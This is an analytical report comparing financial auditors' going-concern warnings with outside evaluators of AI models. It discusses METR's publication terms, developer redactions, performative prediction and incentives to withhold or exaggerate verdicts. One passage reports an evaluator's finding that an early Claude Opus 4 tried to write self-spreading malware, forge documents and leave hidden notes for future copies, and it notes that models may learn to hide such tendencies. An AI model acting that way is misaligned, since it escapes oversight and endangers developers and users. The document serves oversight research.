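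Congress provided another test in 1995, when it made securities lawsuits harder to bring and limited how much an auditor would usually have to pay for losses that others had also caused. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) compared companies that went bankrupt before and after the change, and found that auditors were less likely to have warned about the later ones. The economy was also booming in the late 1990s, which may have made auditors more optimistic, but the simple model does predict fewer warnings when L falls. The rise in warnings after Enron collapsed also fits the model.

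Unlike missed failures, false warnings rarely leave a group of people with large losses who are ready to sue. They are more likely to anger the client, who can usually point out that the auditor was wrong, since most warned companies survive the year. The likely penalty is losing the client, which happens quickly and hurts the partner who made the decision. A lawsuit over a missed failure may come years later, if at all, and the whole firm or its insurer pays. A partner may therefore be more reluctant to warn than is good for the firm.

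### When a warning might cause the failure

An auditor may also hold back for fear that a warning will be self-fulfilling. Banks may refuse to renew the company's loans after a warning, and suppliers may demand cash, which could help cause the failure. Even if this rarely happens, the fear of it could keep auditors silent.

The fear raises the threshold for warning in the simple model. Suppose a warning would add 20 percentage points to the company's chance of failure, and each failure it causes costs the auditor $4 million in lost business and blame. With the other costs unchanged, the auditor should warn only if the company's chance of failing without a warning is above 32%, up from 20%. Harrow Pumps, at 30%, would no longer get a warning.

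In *Going-concern judgments*, Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (2003) tested this fear in a laboratory game between an auditor and a client. The auditor told the client whether it expected the business to survive and which opinion it intended to issue. The client could then accept that opinion or switch auditors. The researchers varied the self-fulfilling effect and the accuracy of the auditor's forecast, and compared the players' choices with what game theory predicts when each player responds as well as possible to the other.

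When going-concern opinions had a self-fulfilling effect, subjects who played auditors issued fewer of them and clients switched auditors more often, as the model predicted. Both effects were stronger when the evidence was a poor predictor of survival. The model also predicted that auditors with inaccurate forecasts would give more clean opinions, but they did not. Clients, however, switched more often when forecasts were inaccurate, perhaps because they saw less reason to accept bad news that might well be wrong.

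The auditors in the game might have stayed silent out of kindness to a client that could survive, or out of self-interest, because a client has more reason to leave if a warning could ruin it. Matsumura and colleagues considered four possible explanations of behaviour: altruism, avoiding losses, seeking risk and playing to hurt the opponent. Several subjects stuck to strategies that fitted one of the explanations other than altruism. Self-interest therefore looks at least as important as sympathy, though a game cannot reproduce an audit partner's long relationship with a client's managers.

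The experiment is useful because the researchers controlled whether the warning itself did damage, which studies of real companies cannot do. It also bears on AI evaluation, where forecasts are less accurate than an auditor's and an unfavourable verdict could badly hurt a developer. If evaluators and developers behave like the subjects, evaluators would withhold unfavourable verdicts more often than their evidence justifies, and developers would look for another evaluator.

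### What evaluators need from developers

METR takes no fees, but developers give it tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models. METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that free tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. This objection is fair for tokens that METR uses for general research, since it would otherwise have to buy them. It is weaker for tokens that METR uses to test the developer's own model, since they are part of the cost of the test and don't make METR richer.

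Gyges also thinks that METR is too small and too close to the people it judges. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. KPMG used more than 250 people for one audit of Silicon Valley Bank. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors must follow detailed rules about personal and financial relationships with their clients. METR's disclosure lets readers take its ties into account but does not remove them.

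The most serious objection is that a developer can end its relationship with an evaluator. A US public company that dismisses its auditor must find another, because it cannot file its annual report without an audit, but a developer may not have to replace its evaluator. The evaluator has only a handful of leading developers to study, so losing one would remove much of its evidence about the field.

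Evaluators may also have reasons to exaggerate. METR's staff chose to work on catastrophic risk, its supporters presumably care about it, and an alarming report attracts more attention than a dull one. These pressures could partly offset METR's dependence on developers, but there is no reason to expect them to offset it exactly.

Some evaluators do take money from developers. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside its offices (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. A paid evaluator is in much the same position as an auditor. If it also sells the developer other services, the British evidence on fees is relevant.

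### Who may cut the report

METR has disclosed the terms on which it published its main reports on developers' models, and those terms have varied considerably within a year.

| Report | What the developer could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the text and could legally block conclusions that relied on non-public information | That OpenAI had this right, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it |
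| Four-company pilot, May 2026 | Each company could leave silently, and could redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Only those redactions that METR thought highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it | That Anthropic had made no redactions |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and how far METR's findings depended on them |

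OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed METR's 2025 report before publication. METR had an informal understanding with them that they would check for confidential information and not interfere with its conclusions about risk. METR reported that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to the review. It was also free to publish anything that relied only on access that had since become public. But it warned readers not to treat the report as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could have enforced its legal right despite the informal understanding.

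Developers can also influence a report through its timetable. METR first received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned this, and software companies often work in a hurry. But even if the developer never objects to the report, an evaluator with two days to repeat its tests will probably find fewer problems than one with two months.

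The 2026 pilot was an improvement in one respect, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve METR's public report on the industry. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as notice and made minor edits in response to their comments. In exchange for this greater freedom, METR let each company leave silently at any time before the company approved the use of its non-public information.

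A silent exit can bias a report even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose five companies join such an exercise and the evaluator finds serious problems at one of them. If that company leaves, the evaluator publishes an accurate report on the other four, and readers conclude that the industry is in better shape than it is. They cannot correct for this, because the report looks the same as it would if only four companies had joined. Even if no company leaves, the option to leave may also influence the evaluator, since harsh private comments could drive a company away.

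METR was unusually open about such effects. It disclosed that its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It had objected only to fairly important redactions, and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

A careful writer might leave out a weakly supported claim about anyone, but it is unclear whether METR would have left out an equally weak claim that was flattering. If it required solid evidence only for claims that might offend a company, the report would become slightly too favourable, even though each decision would look reasonable. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no evidence that it softened its overall verdict. Still, these disclosures show the mechanism that auditing researchers have to infer from data on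 auditor switching and fees.

### The terms of October and November 2026

In September, after the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company should not edit outside reviewers' main findings before publication, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that both companies were still asking for strict control over publication until at least 5 October. This account comes from *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), which adds that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

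Both companies disputed part of this account. OpenAI told Reuters that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that reviewers could disclose when it had made large cuts. Anthropic replied that reviewers it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked.

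Although METR was not a new firm, Anthropic could still veto the misalignment review METR published on 20 October. Its publication is consistent with Anthropic having that right and choosing not to use it. Jurkovic and colleagues explained that Anthropic had engaged them before it announced new terms for evaluators, and that they expected future work to follow different rules. Anthropic's comments on their draft led to minor changes, mostly in wording.

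The companies mainly worried that people working inside one developer could carry its secrets to another. Stan reports that one idea under discussion was to ban reviewers from working at two developers at once. This would protect secrets but also make each evaluator depend on a single developer, like an audit firm with only one client. No evaluator could then repeat METR's assessment of four companies, and a developer's threat to end the relationship would be more serious.

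METR published a statement of its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. Under its transparency section, METR can disclose whether a developer has used its right to redact and whether any findings depend significantly on the redacted information. A day later, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. It argued that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess, and said it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it knows itself.

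Six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories of sensitive information it defined in advance. It also decides whether particular information falls into those categories, so the company being judged would settle any dispute over what they cover.

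The November assessment shows how much a developer can remove from a report even without a veto. METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence that mattered most to those conclusions. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious argument, because a report that helped competitors build dangerous models faster would defeat its purpose. Unfortunately, evidence of how much AI speeds up research often also shows how to achieve that speedup.

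METR dealt with this by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. A reader of the table knows that something is missing but may not know whether it was worrying or reassuring. If an evaluator has five worrying findings and five reassuring ones, and the developer removes four of the worrying ones, the public sees five reassuring findings and one worrying one. A note that four findings are missing would help, but a statement that most of them had made the evaluator more worried would help much more.

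### Which remedies have worked in auditing

The best evidence supports independent audit committees and outside inspection of auditors as remedies. An audit committee is a group of a company's directors who deal with the auditor. Since 2002, US law has required the audit committees of listed companies to consist of independent directors. It has also made the committees, rather than the managers whose work is under review, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor.

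In *Audit Committee Composition and Auditor Reporting* (2000), Carcello and Neal studied distressed US companies before this law, when committees differed more. The larger the share of committee members with ties to the company or its managers, the less likely the auditor was to give a going-concern opinion. In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports* (2003), they found that companies were less likely to dismiss their auditor after a first warning if the committee was more independent, had more governance experience and owned less of the company's stock.

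Companies chose their own committees, so better-run companies may have had both independent directors and more respect for their auditors. Still, the two results fit together, because an independent committee would be expected to produce more warnings by protecting auditors from dismissal. An AI developer could copy the arrangement by letting independent directors or a separate trust choose the evaluator and settle disputes about redactions. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust might do this.

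There is evidence that auditors give more going-concern opinions when their work is open to outside inspection. The PCAOB inspects foreign auditors of companies listed in the US, but for years some foreign governments did not let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect gave more going-concern opinions than those it could not. In *Are PCAOB-Identified Audit Deficiencies Associated with a Change in Reporting Decisions of Triennially Inspected Audit Firms?*, Gramling, Krishnan and Zhang (2011) found that smaller US firms became more likely to warn about distressed clients after inspectors had identified faults in their work.

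More warnings are not necessarily more accurate, and an auditor can satisfy an inspector by becoming more cautious. But the inspections do seem to counteract the pressure from clients. An overseer of AI evaluators could read the unredacted evidence and check whether a developer's cuts had changed the meaning of a report. It would need people who understood the evidence, and it would face a problem Cotra raises about auditing, that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An inspector could therefore check whether an evaluator had been honest and thorough more easily than whether its verdict was right.

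There is also good evidence that auditors respond to the threat of lawsuits, but this effect would be hard to reproduce with AI evaluators. Auditors respond because they can afford to pay for many of their mistakes. An organisation with 35 employees could not pay for a disaster that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first lawsuit would bankrupt it, so making the possible damages ten times larger would not deter it further. Most evaluators would probably respond to the threat by refusing to give verdicts or by giving the same warning about every model.

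Fixed terms, which prevent a company from dismissing its auditor early, have a weaker record. Belgian auditors serve renewable three-year terms. In *Impact of renewable long-term audit mandates on audit quality*, Vanstraelen (2000) found that these auditors were more willing to give clean reports in the first two years of a term than in the last, and that long relationships with a client led to more clean reports. Despite the fixed terms, Belgian auditors gave no warning in most of the cases that Hardies and colleagues studied.

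Forcing companies to change audit firms regularly is a stricter version of the same idea. Spain had such a rule until 1995, and Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009) found in *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?* that auditors there were no more likely to give going-concern opinions under the rule than after its repeal. Frequent changes may even do harm. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) found in *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures* that US auditors missed more failures in the early years with a client, when they presumably knew less about it.

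A fixed term might help AI evaluators more than it has helped auditors, because evaluators have more to fear from losing access. This is a guess based on the difference in incentives, and the evidence from auditing gives it little support. A developer could promise two years of access and agree not to withdraw it because of an unfavourable verdict. Two years is long enough for an evaluator to learn how the company works.

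A field experiment outside accounting supports changing who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated a sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

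Of the studies on these remedies, this one has the strongest design because it randomly assigned factories to the new system. It supports Anthropic's view that pooled funding would be better than the company paying its own evaluator. However, pooled funding was only one of several changes the researchers made at once. An inspector can also check a chimney reading by measuring again the same week, whereas nobody can repeat a forecast of catastrophe to see whether it was correct. Pooled funding might therefore remove the pressure to please a developer without creating the same pressure to be accurate. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic has set 15 December 2026 as its target for proposing how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

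There is hardly any direct evidence on whether standard contracts help, because auditors everywhere already work under standards that fix much of the relationship. A client cannot edit the audit report, and one that withholds important records risks a disclaimer of opinion. AI evaluators currently negotiate such terms with each developer separately, so a developer can choose the evaluator that asks for least. If all evaluators insisted on the same minimum terms, such as no veto and no silent exit, developers could no longer do this. That would work only if evaluators were willing to refuse access on weaker terms.

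Auditing also has a disclosure rule that requires almost the opposite of METR's silent exit. A US public company that changes auditors must announce it within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the old firm, as well as any recent report that was modified because of uncertainty. It must also ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. The rule has not ended opinion shopping, if Chung and colleagues are right, but it does let investors see that a company has changed auditors soon after a warning. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to announce that an evaluation had ended early and let the evaluator state whether it agreed with the reason given.

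## What a published warning sets off

A going-concern opinion can change how investors, lenders, suppliers and managers behave. Some of their reactions make failure more likely and others less likely. An auditor who stays silent for fear of ruining a client assumes that the harmful reactions will outweigh the helpful ones.

### Investors

*Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports* (Menon and Williams, 2010) found that share prices fell by more than market movements could explain when companies disclosed a warning. The fall was larger if the auditor mentioned trouble getting finance, or if the warning itself broke a condition of the company's loans. Share prices showed no detectable reaction at companies with few institutional investors, such as pension funds. Menon and Williams concluded that sophisticated investors were reacting to what they knew about a company's debts and its need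 for money.

But companies tend to publish a warning together with other bad news. *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications* (Myers, Shipman and colleagues, 2018) found that most warnings came out at the same time as the company's annual earnings, which are usually very poor in a year with a warning. When companies announced their earnings first and the warning later, the market's additional reaction to the warning was weak, and much smaller than earlier research had suggested.

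The companies that published everything at once might have been in worse shape, since troubled companies tend to delay their earnings until the audit is finished. But Myers and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in later bankruptcy rates or in how far earnings had fallen short of expectations. Investors seemed to learn about the bankruptcy risk mainly from what managers disclosed with the earnings.

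Investors may react too little to a warning. *The Going-Concern Market Anomaly* (Kausar, Taffler and Tan, 2009) studied first-time warnings from 1993 to 2005 and found that the companies' shares drifted down by 14% over the following year. When an auditor withdrew a warning, share prices reflected the good news at once.

Lenders can do a company more damage than a low share price, which makes selling new shares harder but does not stop the company from paying its bills.

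### Lenders and suppliers

Banks charge companies more interest after a going-concern opinion. *The information role of audit opinions in debt contracting* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2016) found that interest spreads averaged 1.07 percentage points higher on loans made in the year after a going-concern opinion than on loans made after a clean one. Across all the modified opinions in the study, including harmless ones about a change of accounting method, the average increase was only 0.17 points. Banks also made smaller loans and asked for collateral more often after modified opinions.

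After modified opinions, loans also had 3.8% fewer covenants based on accounting figures and 4.2% more covenants of other kinds, according to a summary of the research published by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2018). This makes sense if a bank that doubts the accounts no longer wants to rely on them to detect trouble.

On a $10 million loan, an extra 1.07 percentage points of interest costs $107,000 a year. Harrow Pumps, the invented manufacturer, loses that much in about six days, so the extra interest alone would hardly ruin it. But the study could only include companies that got a loan, so it missed any company that a bank turned away because of a warning. A refusal is the reaction most likely to cause a bankruptcy.

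Some loan contracts put the borrower in breach if it receives a going-concern opinion. Menon and Williams (2016) studied these covenants in *Audit Report Restrictions in Debt Covenants*. Lenders were more likely to include one if the borrower was weak or the loan was long. A warning could do the most harm to companies with such a covenant, and they were also more likely to receive one.

Suppose Harrow Pumps' old loan contains this covenant. On 31 March 2028 the company has $10.5 million in cash and owes $10 million, due in October. If its auditor gives a warning and the bank demands immediate repayment, the company is left with $0.5 million, enough for about a month. The warning would bring the crisis forward from October to the end of April and remove six months in which the second bank might have signed. The old bank would have a strong reason to demand repayment, because Harrow Pumps can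 repay it in full in March but would be $3 million short by October.

A warning can also lead suppliers to stop shipping goods and customers to stop paying bills, according to a Financial Times description quoted by Enomoto and Asano (2025) in *The Real Effects of Going Concern Information on Investment Decisions*. They also cite a 2024 study by Höfmann, Pott and Quick, in which bank directors relied less on a company's accounts and tended to decide against lending when the audit report contained a going-concern section.

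### Managers

Warnings can also push a company to save itself. The professors Ning Ren and Yun Zhu give examples from several well-known companies in *Going Concern Opinions, Institutional Ownership, and CEO Compensation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). After Ernst & Young warned about the Texas utility Dynegy Holdings in 2011, most of its directors said they would not consider standing for re-election, and its chief executive and finance chief said they might leave. The electronics maker Sharp announced 5,000 job cuts after a warning in 2012, but it had already been cutting salaries and selling assets, so it might have cut the jobs anyway.

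Ren and Zhu also studied warnings from 1995 to 2012. They found that after a warning, boards cut executives' pay, companies replaced top managers and auditors, and large shareholders sold some of their stock. To show that the warnings caused these changes, they relied on a new US auditing standard, which they assumed had made auditors more willing to issue warnings without affecting how companies were run. That assumption is doubtful because the standard concerned audits of companies' internal controls, which are part of how a company is run.

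Changing auditors does not improve a company's finances, but Belgian companies that received a warning in the last year of their auditor's three-year term were four times as likely to change auditors when the term ended as those warned earlier in the term (Vanstraelen, *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect*, 2003).

The best evidence of corrective action comes from Japan, which since 2003 has required listed companies to publish a restructuring plan along with a going-concern note in their accounts. *Going Concern Notes, Downsizing, and Exit* (Saruyama and Xu, 2019) found that companies with a note cut their assets, debts and workforce more sharply than other companies in serious trouble. The survivors made more sales per yen of assets, but their profits stayed low for a long time. Companies with a note were also more likely to go bankrupt in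 the following year.

Companies can cut back too far. Enomoto and Asano compared Japanese companies that disclosed going-concern problems between 2010 and 2020 with other distressed companies that did not, and found that the disclosing companies invested too little. They found this for both of Japan's types of disclosure, but the evidence was more robust for the milder type, which a company makes when its rescue plan should work and its auditor gives no warning. Companies with close ties to a bank were less affected, probably because the bank already knew their situation and did not have to rely on the disclosure.

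### Does the warning cause the failure?

Warned companies go bankrupt far more often than unwarned ones, but they would do so even if warnings had no effect, because auditors warn about the weakest companies. To measure the self-fulfilling effect, a researcher needs to know how many of the warned companies would have failed without a warning.

Comparing warned companies with unwarned ones in similar trouble probably overstates how much a warning raises the risk of bankruptcy. Myers and colleagues matched companies on profitability, debt and measures of distress, and found that about 9.0% of the warned companies went bankrupt, compared with 0.5% of their matches. If the warning caused the whole difference, it would multiply a company's risk by 18, which is hard to believe when share prices barely react. More likely, the matches were much healthier than they looked. The auditors knew about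 broken loan agreements, doubtful rescue plans and lost suppliers that the researchers' data did not cover.

Studies that compare companies in this way have reached different results:

- In Britain, Citron and Taffler looked for a self-fulfilling effect in two papers, from 1992 and 2001, and found no convincing evidence of one.
- In Belgium, Vanstraelen found that warnings significantly increased the probability of bankruptcy. Belgian companies get most of their outside money from lenders, who might be expected to know about a borrower's troubles without a public warning.
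- In the US, Gleason, Nagle and colleagues (2022), in *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy*, found that warned companies were more likely to go bankrupt in the next year than unwarned ones with similar distress risk.

Gleason and colleagues also found that the difference was larger around the governance scandals of 2002 but not during the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Investors may have paid more attention to auditors after Enron, whereas in 2008 banks were refusing credit to many companies whether or not they had a warning. The companies auditors warned about in 2002 may also have been weaker in ways the data did not show.

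Weaknesses in a company that researchers can't see make the effect of a warning look larger than it is. The British result is therefore evidence against a large effect, though it could easily have missed a small one. The Belgian and American results are consistent with warnings causing bankruptcies, but also with auditors just knowing more than researchers do.

*Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions* (Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) tries to separate two explanations for bankruptcies that follow a warning. "Prediction" means that the auditor foresaw the bankruptcy, and "inducement" that the warning helped to cause it. *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues), a later study involving three of the same researchers, examines how much the answer depends on what auditors privately know. It uses 20,773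 annual records of US public companies from 2000 to 2014. Auditors had given 1,535 warnings, and 282 of the warned companies (18%) filed for bankruptcy within a year, compared with about 1.2% of the rest.

In their model, the chance that a company goes bankrupt is Φ(b + u). Here b depends on public information and on whether the company received a warning, u stands for what the auditor privately knows, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If public information implies a 2% chance, bad news with a u of 1 raises it to about 15%. A higher u also makes the auditor more likely to give a warning, so companies that receive warnings will go bankrupt more often even if the warnings do no harm.

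Nobody can observe u, so Papakostas and colleagues tried several assumptions about how much it varies. The table shows their estimates for the average company, whether or not it had received a warning.

| Assumed private information | Chance of bankruptcy without a warning | With a warning | Added by the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none (standard deviation of u: 0.1) | 1.5% | 11.5% | 10.0 points |
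| Moderate (0.5) | 1.8% | 6.0% | 4.1 points |
| Large (1.0) | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.7 points |
| Large, and mostly bad news (1.05) | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.3 points |

The largest estimate is about 36 times the smallest, although all four come from the same data. The first row is the least plausible, because auditors who read board minutes and lenders' letters surely learn something. Estimates for single companies are also uncertain. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, received a warning on its 2009 accounts. Under the moderate assumption, the warning raised its chance of bankruptcy within a year from 2.9% to 10.7%. Under the assumption that auditors usually know little but occasionally have very bad news, the warning raised that chance from 4.0% to 6.3%.

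The differences between companies are more convincing evidence than the averages. Under the moderate assumption, a warning added about 12 points for companies whose debts exceeded their assets by more than a tenth, and about 3 for the others. The effect also tended to be larger for companies with a credit rating. Both results fit the known ways that warnings do damage, since lenders can enforce covenants and rating agencies can downgrade the company.

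Papakostas and colleagues concluded that warnings had caused at least some bankruptcies unless auditors' private information was extremely powerful. But their model assumed that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely, which they called "uncontroversial", so it could not produce an average effect below zero. When they fitted a more traditional model without this assumption, some estimates were negative, which they regarded as unreasonable. Those estimates may have been statistical noise, but some warnings may really have saved companies.

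On balance, the studies support the view that publishing a warning makes some companies more likely to fail. The effect is probably small for most companies, and it is strongest where loan contracts let lenders act on the warning. Most warned companies survive the year, so the studies do not support the claim that a warning usually causes failure.

### Warnings that save the company

A warning is self-fulfilling if it causes the failure of a company that would otherwise have survived. It can also prevent a failure by frightening the company's managers into selling a division or its bank into renegotiating the debt.

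The thousand distressed companies invented to illustrate error rates included 220 with a warning, of which 33 failed. Suppose that someone could also see what would have happened to each of the 220 without one:

| | Fails with a warning | Survives with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Would have failed without one | 29 | 10 |
| Would have survived without one | 4 | 177 |

Without any warnings, 39 of these companies would have failed. The warnings saved ten of them but ruined four companies that would otherwise have survived, so the number of failures fell by six. The usual scoring wrongly counts the warnings about the four as correct, because those companies went bankrupt, and the warnings about the ten as false, because those companies survived.

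A study of averages would measure only the net change of six. Even a perfect experiment that found no effect on the bankruptcy rate could not rule out that warnings ruined some companies and saved just as many. The Japanese evidence makes both effects plausible, since warned companies restructured more aggressively and also went bankrupt more often. In a 1995 study cited by Saruyama and Xu, Nogler found that warned companies that restructured their debts were more likely to get a clean opinion later. This is consistent with warnings saving some companies, but lenders may have agreed to restructure the debts of companies that were going to recover anyway.

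### Forecasts that change the odds

Most methods for judging forecasts assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome, as is true of weather forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of cases where it does. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

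In the ordinary case, outcomes come from a fixed distribution D, and a good forecast f has a low expected loss, such as a low Brier score. In the performative case the distribution depends on the forecast, so it becomes D(f). Perdomo and colleagues call the expected loss the performative risk:

PR(f) = the average of loss(z, f), where the outcome z comes from D(f)

The forecast f appears twice, because it determines both what happens and how far the forecast was from it.

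Suppose an evaluator publishes a probability f that a model will cause a serious incident within six months. The developer adds more safeguards when f is higher, so the actual chance of an incident becomes 30% − f/2. The table shows the evaluator's expected Brier score.

| Published forecast | Actual chance after the developer responds | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.300 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
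| 27.5% | 16.25% | 0.149 |
| 60% | 0% | 0.360 |

Only the 20% forecast is accurate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because the forecaster would have no reason to revise it after seeing the results. An evaluator who first published 30% would find a true rate of 15%, then publish 15% and find 22.5%, and gradually settle at 20%. If the developer reacted much more strongly, the forecasts could swing back and forth without settling.

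However, an evaluator gets the best score by publishing 27.5% while knowing that the true figure will be about 16%. Exaggerating makes the incident rarer, and rarer events are easier to score well on. A forecast of 60% does the most good, because it removes the danger completely, but it gets the worst score in the table.

A self-fulfilling effect creates the opposite incentive. If the actual chance were 20% + f/2, a forecast of 40% would be accurate, but the evaluator would get a better score by publishing 0%. In these examples, at least, a scoring system that ignores such effects would therefore reward auditors for keeping quiet and AI evaluators for exaggerating.

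An evaluator could avoid the problem by forecasting what would happen if the developer changed nothing. But if the developer responds, nobody will observe that outcome or be able to score the forecast against it.

### How AI developers have responded

Developers have changed models, safeguards and documents after unfavourable findings from outsiders. In the case closest to a going-concern warning, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it internally or externally. According to the system card Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, Apollo had seen the early version try to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though the attempts would probably not have worked. Anthropic blamed most of this on a training problem that made the early version too willing to follow harmful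 instructions. It fixed the problem and released a later version.

The public never used the model that Apollo had warned about, so nobody can say whether the warning was correct. It is also unclear how much difference the warning made, because Anthropic would probably have corrected so serious a fault anyway. A developer that trains away the behaviour an evaluator has complained about may remove the underlying tendency or only teach the model to hide it, and results on the same tests would improve in either case.

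OpenAI's response to a more specific finding is easier to judge. In September 2025 it said the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with other weaknesses, the flaws could let an attacker take over the user's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. Testers could confirm the repair by repeating the attack. But the center had reported existing flaws rather than forecasting how likely a disaster was.

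Some changes affect only the developer's argument. Anthropic changed its public report after METR's May 2026 review found the evidence in its case on automated research inadequate. METR promised to publish a further review if the final text contained other changes that mattered to its opinion. A better argument is useful to readers, but it leaves the model as dangerous as before, just as a company that describes its debts more clearly still owes the same amount.

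These cases show that developers sometimes act on outside criticism, but not how often. The public knows about them because the developer or the evaluator chose to publish them. If a developer ignored a private warning or quietly dropped a model because of one, outsiders might never find out.

### When the verdict is favourable

Reassurance can also change what people do. Silicon Valley Bank's clean audit gave depositors who trusted it less reason to move their money. A developer whose model is judged "low risk" might release it sooner, offer it to more people, or monitor it less closely. The developer's customers might give the model more access to their systems.

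Suppose an evaluator correctly estimates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe for a limited release, and the developer then cites that estimate to support a release ten times as large. If every use carries the same small risk, the chance rises to about 1%. The evaluator made no error, but the estimate helped bring about a larger release that it did not cover.

METR's verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how this could happen. The verdict rested partly on OpenAI's assurance that the model did no security-critical work without some human oversight. A manager who read that the risk was "very low" might have removed that oversight as unnecessary, and the verdict would then have undermined one of its own assumptions. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so. Such an effect would be hard to detect because a developer rarely knows, let alone announces, how careful it would have been after a worse verdict.

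### What a false warning costs

A going-concern warning can cause the failure it predicts. Even if Harrow Pumps would otherwise have found a lender, its bank may react to the warning by calling in the loan, and the company then fails. An AI evaluator's warning does not normally cause the harm it predicts. A developer that believes a false warning about a biological weapon may delay the model, restrict access or spend money on unnecessary safeguards, but none of these responses helps anyone make the weapon.

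A delay can still do harm, because the developer loses revenue, and patients, scientists and businesses wait longer for a useful product. Suppose a warning delays a model by three months at a total cost of $500 million, and safeguards added in the meantime remove half of a 2% chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The expected saving is $1 billion, twice the cost of the delay. Yet in 98% of such cases no catastrophe would have happened even without the warning, and the developer could complain that the evaluator had caused a $500 million loss for nothing.

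A published warning can sometimes make harm more likely. An evaluator who publishes the details of a weakness may help attackers use it before the developer can repair it. A warning about what a model can do may attract people who want to use that capability. If only the more careful developers respond to warnings, a less careful competitor may reach the same capability first. Evaluators can reduce the first two risks by withholding technical details, but the third depends on how other companies and governments behave.

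Published warnings can also distort the two professions' records, in opposite directions. An auditor's record improves when a going-concern warning ruins a company that would have survived. But if an AI warning leads a developer to prevent a catastrophe, the evaluator's record gets worse, because observers see only that the predicted catastrophe didn't happen.

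## Whether evaluators should issue such verdicts, and in what form

Accountants have argued about whether auditors should judge the future. In 1974 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the main US professional body, set up a commission to study what the public could reasonably expect of auditors. Its chairman was Manuel Cohen, who had previously chaired the SEC. At the time, an auditor who was worried about a lawsuit or the company's survival gave a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts were fair "subject to" the outcome. The Cohen Commission's 1978 report recommended that auditors stop qualifying their opinions for this reason if the accounts described the uncertainty properly.

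The Commission thought that auditors had no special ability to predict such outcomes. It wanted managers to describe the uncertainty in the notes, auditors to check the description, and investors to draw their own conclusions. It also worried that a warning could do harm, because lenders tended to treat it as another reason to refuse a loan, on top of the facts behind it. The auditor then in effect decided whether the company could get the money it needed.

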